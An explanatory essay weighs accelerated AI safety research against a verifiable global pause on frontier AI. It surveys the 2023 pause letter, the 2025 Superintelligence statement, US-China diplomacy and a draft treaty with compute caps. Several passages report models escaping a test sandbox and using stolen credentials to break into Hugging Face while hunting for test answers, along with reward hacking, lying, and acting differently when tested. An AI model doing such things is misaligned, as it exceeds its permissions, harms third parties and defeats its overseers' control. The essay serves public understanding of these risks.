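# Safety research or a global pause: how to respond to a race to artificial general intelligence

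## The race to AGI and the two proposed responses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of American companies are trying to build it, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Many leaders of the American companies say that the result could be catastrophic, but that they cannot safely stop while their rivals continue. One proposed response is to let the race continue and speed up safety research, on the reasoning that a solution would help every developer. The other is a pause or slowdown that all the major developers accept and can verify.

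### What the companies are racing to build

There is no agreed test for AGI, and the informal standard has tended to move as machines improve. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to set a fixed standard. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and vision, taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. The tests resemble those psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since replaced both. The scale leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so a perfect score would not mean that AI could do every job. Other definitions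 differ considerably. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered one based on whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The usual account is that it might arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, stronger AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI. Parts of the process already exist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Coding is only part of research, and people still choose much of what to try, but the figure explains why developers now talk about recursive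 self-improvement as close.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at any time and the companies that build them. American companies at the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In China, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Followers can catch up in ways that leaders cannot easily block, by studying open-weight models, which anyone may download, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

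Everyone in the race has reason to fear losing it. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, and a country that falls behind may face a rival with better weapons, better intelligence and a faster-growing economy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, described the race more harshly in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He compared the racers to drivers heading at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog, many of whom expect that whoever reaches the edge first will gain enough power to turn round and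 stop the others.

The cliff in Tegmark's picture is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". It says people could lose control by passively handing it over, or because AI systems work to undermine the measures meant to contain them.

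A small incident in July 2026 made the second route easier to imagine. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, so there was no lasting loss of control.

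Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a lasting loss of control is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Testing does not remove the uncertainty, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Supporting either response to the race therefore means acting under uncertainty, and someone who thinks the danger is small will have less reason to accept the burdens of either.

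### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI models more capable, for example through larger training runs, better training methods and tools that let a model work longer without help. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm. Its central branch is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, but the field is wider. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists work on assessing risk, from testing single systems to predicting their effects on society, and on specifying what a system is for, building it accordingly and checking that it meets the specification.

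Alignment research and product development overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also improves the product. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, Amodei wrote that the science of steering models has "some commercial benefits", but that the intensity of the race would make it ever harder to concentrate on the dangers of autonomous AI. He concluded that only legislation would fix this.

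His worry is about resources. Both kinds of research need people who understand large models, who are scarce, and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. If a company uses a cluster of chips for a month to probe one model for hidden faults, it cannot use that cluster to train the next model that month, and the release has to wait until the probing is over. This extra cost, delay or lost performance is called the safety tax. OpenAI incurred some of it after the Hugging Face breach, when it had to pause its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

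A rival that does less safety work moves ahead, at least for a while. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected scores and comments from 272 experts. After reading the others' comments, one participant revised their scores because quite severe harms could be traced back to competition, through "corner-cutting on safety" and pressure to release products sooner. That is one anonymous opinion, but some AI developers now say similar things about their own field. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

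### Who would stop, and for how long

A pause is a halt to the development of AI beyond a set level, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. This definition doesn't specify who halts, and people have misunderstood one another on this point. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate about pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. David Manheim, who took part, was surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were attacking something the supporters had not proposed.

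The smallest version is a pause by one company. OpenAI has pledged in its safety policy that if a model reaches the "critical" tier of risk, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. A company with a clear lead could also stop just before its models become dangerous, without needing anyone's permission, and use the lead for safety work. But a developer two years ahead can stop for slightly less than two years before a rival catches up, and it has to guess both how long its lead is and when its models will become dangerous.

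A pause by one country binds only the companies inside its borders. Like a pause by a single company, it is unilateral restraint, and it raises the same objection on a larger scale, that rivals will carry on. Mutual restraint, in which all the main rivals pause together, removes that objection if it holds, but it is much harder to negotiate. It also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Participants in the 2023 debate thought a successful pause would roughly involve governments banning models above a certain size, tracking high-performance chips at home, and refusing to export chips to countries that stayed out.

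A permanent ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. Few people in the debate thought that anyone could maintain one, since chips and training methods improve until people can build dangerous systems on modest computers. Pacing, at the other end of the range, means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei and many other industry figures asked for this in 2026.

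Most advocates of a pause ask for a mutual one. The best-known appeal, Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Critics often argued against a unilateral pause instead. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* responded to the letter by warning that "advocates of a unilateral halt" ignored what it would do to democracies facing China. This is a reasonable argument against one country stopping alone, but it doesn't address what the letter proposed. The objection is understandable, though, because the letter named no country and offered no plan for bringing in Chinese developers or checking on them. A reader could reasonably suspect that a halt arranged in a hurry would bind American companies and few others.

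### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The letter appeared in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the companies would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

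No company paused, and no government forced one to. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports an explanation from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to pause, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments.

Altman instead complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he nonetheless signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reports. The statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action.

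Few people defended the proposed six-month pause. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to argue for a short, simple pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause of that length might change nothing. It might also leave an overhang, meaning unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Tegmark, who had helped lead the effort, told Albergotti that he never expected an immediate halt. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that the letter did help make fears about AI normal.

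The episode is weak evidence about whether a mutual pause can work, because nobody tried one. The request came without a treaty text, inspectors or government backing. The episode is better evidence that competitors will not stop just because someone asks them to.

The institute's next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, was shorter and asked for more. Released on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done safely and that the result will stay under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition has no fixed end date and is not defined by comparison with a particular model. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Bengio and his fellow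 AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice. By August 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed.

The signatories describe the statement in different ways. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone goes ahead. The text allows both readings because it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. If the conditions are never met, the prohibition would be permanent in practice.

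Public opinion seems to favor the signatories' position. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the institute, note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. They find that most of the criticism has concerned feasibility, since each state still has a reason to continue even though states might be better off if all of them stopped.

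In 2026 the question spread from campaigners to company leaders and governments. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the means to slow AI development, and that Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety urged the companies to pace development together. A Chinese state-backed newspaper dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook".

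The disagreement is over which response would lower the risk more, given limited money, talent and political effort, and whether one gets in the way of the other. Hardly anyone in the debate opposes safety research, and few would refuse a slowdown that bound everyone and had no drawbacks. But a researcher who spends a year on methods for inspecting data centres can't spend that year on alignment, and a government that uses its influence with Beijing to seek a pause has less left for other things.

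## The case for accelerating safety research instead of pausing

People who would put their effort into safety research instead of a pause don't have to like the race. Many of them think it is dangerous and expect it to continue anyway. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A country that pauses does not stop the others.
2. The main rivals cannot agree on a pause that binds all of them, or check that everyone is keeping it, before dangerous systems arrive.
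3. One developer can use safety knowledge without leaving less of it for the rest, and no developer wants a system it cannot control. Rivals would therefore adopt a conclusive solution too.
4. More money, more compute and the labour of AI systems can bring that solution sooner.

Supporters of this view conclude that money, talent and political effort should go to safety research. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to expect a pause to fail, while premises 3 and 4 are reasons to expect research to succeed. Someone can accept one pair and doubt the other, and few supporters defend all four.

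### Why a pause might fail

Premise 1 is mostly a claim about China. *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (Financial Radars, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby wrote after travelling through Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Mallaby was convinced that China had already drawn level with the United States, though most estimates show a wider gap. He also reported that Chinese firms had got round American limits on chip exports by renting capacity in foreign data centres. If the United States cannot hold China back while developing AI at full speed, it is hard to see how it could do so by pausing. Mallaby concluded that Washington should work with Beijing on safety.

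Others dispute premise 1 and question whether a pause by one country would hand the lead to another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argues more narrowly that although American companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, the fiercest pressure on them since ChatGPT appeared seems to have come from one another. If she is right, a pause that bound every American company would remove much of that pressure, even if China did not join.

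In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known defence of premise 2, writing that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage at length. Aschenbrenner reasoned that governments will take the danger seriously only once they believe in AGI. But they will then also believe that economic and military supremacy depends on it, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so they will have reason to cheat on a treaty as well as to want one.

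In arms control, "breakout" means leaving an agreement and building the weapon before the other side can respond. Aschenbrenner thought breakout would be too easy with AI, because the country that broke away could race through recursive self-improvement to a decisive advantage. He added that climate treaties, which he thought were a dramatically easier problem, had not gone well. His claim was about a tight race. The argument is weaker when one country is far ahead, because it could lose some of its lead to a cheating rival and still respond in time.

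Hunter Ash, whom the same essay quotes, argued in 2026 that the nuclear precedent treaty supporters usually cite does not apply to AGI. Nuclear peace, he said, depends on countries being able to build weapons without using them. Each side keeps missiles in reserve, and the threat of retaliation stops the other from striking. If AGI is as dangerous as its critics believe, he wrote, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that keeps its promise not to build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival secretly builds one that does what its makers intend, the rival has won. Ash concluded that deterrence can work only if people put the chance of disaster well above 50 percent, a threshold that the essay disputes using game theory.

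Ash is an awkward ally for safety researchers. He describes himself as about as far from their camp as anyone could be, and he concludes that nobody can leave the race. His argument supports premise 2, but without premises 3 and 4 it is only an argument for racing. Aschenbrenner's plan at least included safety, since he wanted America to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment.

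The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given two further reasons. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he says in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He argues that countries would give up far more by stopping AI than by giving up nuclear weapons, which are only good for blowing things up, because AI will improve health care, education and most industries. He also argues that no country could monitor what another was developing without access to all its servers, and that the other would refuse because inspectors could then see everything. Hinton's point about benefits counts most against stopping AI altogether, because a pause on AI above a set level would leave today's systems and most of the uses he lists in place. His point about servers applies to any pause that needs inspection.

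A pause could take a long time to negotiate. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, yet the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. A treaty limiting the most valuable technology in either economy would presumably take longer. Asialink still considers the statement a success because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

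Some people think even a slowdown short of a pause is unrealistic. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismisses Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI development as "an unrealistic proposal" that seems mostly aimed at political control of AI.

Several writers argued in autumn 2026 that a deal needs less goodwill than premise 2 assumes. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. The law professor Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which the United States would give up throttling in exchange for pacing.

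Beijing has also shown signs of interest. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by Chinese leaders. In one, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the 2025 World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a severe and obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI campaigns for a halt and chose the quotations with that in mind. Ding's remedy was also vague. He proposed discussions about rules under the United Nations.

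Premise 2 raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether either side would gain by breaking a mutual pause, which Aschenbrenner and Ash address. The second is whether anyone could verify and enforce the pause, which is Hinton's worry about the servers. Inspection could be lighter if neither side had much to gain by cheating.

### Why a solution might spread

Premise 3 is the most hopeful part of the argument. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A method for training a model to be honest is non-rival because every laboratory can use it at once after somebody publishes it, whereas two companies cannot both use all of a chip at the same time. One success could therefore protect everyone, but a pause fails if one important developer stays out.

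Geoffrey Hinton argues that preventing an AI takeover is the one area where every government's interests coincide. In Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks*, an interview from a conference in Shanghai, he says that if any country found a good way to prevent a takeover, "they would be very happy to share it with other countries". An American or Chinese system that escaped human control would threaten both countries. Hinton compares this with the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to prevent a nuclear war while competing in almost everything else. He suggests that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results, so that none would have to open its best models to the others.

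Some safety knowledge is unsuitable for sharing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, wants the United States and China to exchange methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. It concedes that working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. It therefore proposes weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. For example, it says Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Those figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure a model's safety so exactly. The rule is still better than a simple yes or no, because much alignment research also makes products better.

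The word "conclusive" in premise 3 also matters, because a rival must be able to tell that a solution works and be willing to accept the safety tax of using it. Rivals would quickly adopt a method that visibly prevented failures without a safety tax, but they would be much less willing to adopt one that slowed a model by a third to guard against a failure nobody had yet seen.

Reports differ on how seriously China's AI industry takes safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Several people its researchers spoke to argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. By December, Thorbecke (2026) judged in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side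 issue. Both accounts can be true if attitudes are changing, but a company that sees safety as paperwork may adopt only what its regulator asks for.

People who are not developers pose a further difficulty. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that open-weight models are widely thought to trail the closed frontier by three to six months, and that users can sometimes strip out their guardrails. If so, even if every company adopted a safety solution, someone could still remove it from a downloaded copy. To address this, Hinton wants the organisations with the most resources to build very powerful benevolent AIs that "keep control of the malicious AIs made by the bad actors". That would work only if the benevolent systems stayed stronger, so his plan depends heavily on who is ahead when the solution arrives. People who disagree about whether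 a safety solution would reach every developer are disagreeing about Premise 3.

### What more money and compute could buy

Hinton says developers cannot edit a neural network line by line, as they would ordinary software. They write code that specifies how the network learns, and it then learns its behaviour from data, so they have roughly as much control over it as a parent has over a child. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably benevolent, and he calls the work urgent. Supporters of premise 4 take this as a sign of neglect. A field that has had little money and few people may still have easy discoveries left to make.

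A sceptic can argue from the same facts that if nobody knows what a solution would look like, extra money may pay for many papers and no solution. Money has sped up progress on problems people already understood, such as sequencing a genome, but it is less clear that it can produce an insight.

AI labour makes the premise more plausible than it was a few years ago. A model that can write most of a company's code can also write code for safety experiments, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. But capability researchers can use the same models. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, whichever would have finished first still finishes first, just sooner. To change the order, safety research has to gain more from AI labour than capability research does, or receive a larger share of it.

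Hinton told Yicai Global that at least a third of computing resources should go towards keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. This is a demanding request, and it is closer to a slowdown than it looks. A company that followed his advice alone would put itself at a large competitive disadvantage, so the same competition that makes companies unwilling to pause also discourages voluntary safety spending. Governments can avoid part of the problem by paying for extra research themselves, or by requiring every company to spend the same proportion. At least across borders, the second option needs some of the agreement and checking that are impossible according to premise 2.

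The dispute over premise 4 is about how quickly safety research can progress, and whether it can progress faster than capability research. This also matters to people who want to slow frontier AI development, since a slowdown is only worthwhile if researchers can use the time well.

### Three strengths of the claim

Supporters of safety research do not all claim the same thing, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as if they did.

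The strongest claim is that solving the safety problem would make a pause unnecessary. If developers could build a superintelligence that reliably cared about people, a pause would prevent only other harms, such as misuse or unemployment. Hinton came close to this claim in July 2025 when he called benevolent AI "the only hope". In an interview with GZERO Media (2025) that December, he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about human well-being after it became more intelligent than people.

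But Hinton's views are weak evidence against a pause, because between those two interviews he was among the first to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. He may have changed his mind about whether anyone could stop the race, or he may think a ban is worth asking for even if it is unlikely. The claim is also incomplete, whoever makes it, because a solution removes the need for a pause only once it exists, and the race continues until then.

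A more moderate claim is that safety research is the better choice because it is useful whether or not a pause happens. If the race continues, developers will need the research. If a pause happens, they will need it before they can safely resume. A failed campaign for a treaty may produce little of lasting use. Some supporters go further and say that a pause would damage safety research, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023.

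Even if research helps with or without a pause, it isn't necessarily the better use of money. Suppose, for illustration, that a sum spent on research would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point with or without a pause, and that a pause would cut it by 20 points. If the same sum spent on diplomacy raised the chance of a pause by 10 points, it would lower the risk by two points on average, more than research would. If it raised the chance by only two points, it would lower the risk by 0.4 points, and research would be the better use. So this version of the argument still relies on premise 2, though it only needs a pause to be unlikely, not impossible. It also depends on how much a pause would improve safety, which people dispute separately.

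Many of the autumn 2026 articles on the United States and China take a position close to this moderate one. They accept that neither country will slow down and ask what can still be done. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that the two governments "aren't ready to slow down but they still have plenty to talk about". In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe both laboratories and governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to keep going whatever the other does. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind.

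Zhang and Du think cooperation can still survive if it is narrow. The United States and China both want AI-enabled cyber incidents contained before they spread through third countries, shared software and global supply chains. The United States can want this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay published that April, also appeals to self-interest, arguing that someone who uses AI to engineer a pathogen endangers both countries whether they live "in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at a Beijing university, agrees that no major power wants to fall behind and that no country can manage some of the most serious risks alone.

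This programme is sensible and governments could start on it quickly, but it falls far short of solving alignment. Containing an incident helps if people can recover from it, but advocates of a pause fear an incident that would make recovery impossible.

The most modest claim is only that safety research should come first, which leaves room for a pause later. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton called joint American and Chinese work on training AI not to want to take over the "thin end of a wedge" and a good start. Thorbecke's hopes for official talks are similarly limited. The two governments had said they would resume AI safety talks after a two-year break, and she thought success would mean each side learning what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

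She also wanted the talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest, because a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that they could become another attempt to contain the country. Salib's proposal relies on a threat, which could deepen that suspicion. Governments may therefore have to choose between building confidence slowly through research and applying pressure that might produce a wider deal. This choice was a practical one. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that month that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting.

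### Programmes that put the argument into practice

The most ambitious plan, still only a proposal, is Hinton's call for an international effort to set up research institutes that would study how to train benevolent AI and how to keep the most powerful systems benevolent. The Singapore Consensus already provides part of an agenda for such institutes, because it lists research problems that scientists from rival countries could work on without revealing much about their best models. The institutes would still need funding for staff and computers.

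Public funds can do that on a small scale. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. This is the kind of spending recommended in premise 4, because it adds to the total without asking any company to give up its place in the race. The fund is tiny compared with what the frontier companies spend, and Alibaba's investment plan alone is more than two thousand times as large.

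Companies have begun to share some tools too. In July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, dozens of firms led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says members will build and share open tools, and use open technologies to find, repair and disclose software weaknesses. The founders compare the alliance to open-source software, which became a common foundation for competing companies.

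The alliance is some evidence for premise 3, because competitors agreed to pool defences that help all of them. But it works mainly on cybersecurity, which protects systems from attack and does little to change an AI system's goals. The members also had another motive, because a joint security programme makes a ban on open-weight models look less necessary. Perrigo reports that many of them had just signed an open letter urging the American government not to impose such a ban. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

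According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the full execution traces, or step-by-step records, of the agents that had attacked it. As of 27 July 2026, OpenAI had agreed to neither. Many people could use such knowledge at once, since every developer could study the traces to learn how the models escaped. It may still stay private because, as Zhang and Du point out, a company that reports its failures makes everyone else safer but bears the burden itself and may show attackers where the weaknesses are.

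## The case for a global halt

The main argument for stopping first is that superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Supporters of a halt usually want safety research too, but they argue that nobody can make a superintelligence safe today and that learning how could take decades. A race leaves less time for that work and draws people and compute away from it. One uncontrolled superintelligence could also harm everyone, wherever it was built, so it isn't enough for the most careful developer to succeed. If all this is right, safety research without a halt will probably come too late.

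Suppose safety research would take 20 years at its present pace and superintelligence is five years away. Researchers would have to work four times as fast to finish in time, but a 15-year halt would let them finish at their present pace. If the research needed only three more years, no halt would be necessary. Nobody knows either number, so much of the disagreement is about what to do given that uncertainty.

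### Why safety research could come too late

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty. They work at MIRI, so they write as advocates of a halt. Like Hinton, they stress that developers can't simply edit a model to give it a particular goal.

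Advocates of a halt argue that alignment is behind schedule, citing much easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still jailbreak models by wording requests to get output that the developer has tried to block. Models also lie to users and reward hack (find unintended ways to score well on tasks).

Jailbreaks are weak evidence about loss of control, because a model that a user can trick isn't necessarily pursuing aims of its own. Reward hacking is stronger evidence, because the system is pursuing something its developers didn't intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites newer examples, including investigations of the Hugging Face breach, as evidence that models knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such failures show that present methods are unreliable, but not how long it would take to find better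 ones.

One objection to a halt is that AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". The first AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a system capable enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to trust the early AGIs or find a way to get honest work from systems they didn't trust. The paper only outlines these arguments and has no experiments to show how likely the plan is to fail.

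The paper proposes preparing for a halt that could last "potentially decades", although it says even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Its reasons are that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments would also need time to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. This position is easier to defend than the claim that alignment *will* take decades, because governments can end a long halt early, while a short one may run out before the work is done.

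Advocates of a halt also argue that the danger doesn't have to be probable to justify one. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are far less likely than that and would kill far fewer people. The survey answers are opinions about something that has never happened, but a reader who shares them can support a halt while thinking that alignment will probably succeed.

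Advocates want the halt to be global because they believe one failure would harm everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it. The world has survived those failures so far. It might not survive one failure of a treaty on superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues want the treaty's members to prevent development everywhere, including in countries that refuse to sign.

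### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of Congress had asked the institute for concrete proposals, though it describes its writers as "not policy experts". The November 2025 version has fifteen articles, with historical precedents for each.

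The United States and China would sign first, because they lead in AI and could persuade or pressure most other countries to follow. They would form an Executive Council on which each had a veto, and other powerful states might join later. A technical body would track chips and update the detailed rules. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party to the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

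The draft's main limit is on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap on further training of existing models would be 10²³. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ cap and released many of them openly. A treaty couldn't recall those models, but it could stop people from making large changes to them.

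These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the main cap to train its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10²⁵ operations at about 30 as of 2025. The draft would therefore forbid training new models as large as some already in use. The cap is deliberately low, to leave a margin in case training methods improve. People could still use existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty took effect. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

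The chip rules make the training caps enforceable. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how it was used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on undeclared chips would be possible but impractically slow. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Factories could keep making new ones under supervision, but the council could limit their output, and countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy any.

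The most unusual provision is a ban on some kinds of research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. It also covers better AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide whether to forbid each restricted activity outright or allow it under monitoring.

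The agreement would have no end date, though its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the United States or China, this would mean giving up much of an industry, and it is hard to imagine either complying. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow members to use sabotage or military force against a project to build superintelligence, including one in a country that had never signed.

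### Why ban research, and why not pause later

AI improves because developers use more compute and because researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on compute alone would not stop the second kind of progress. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger at the start. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

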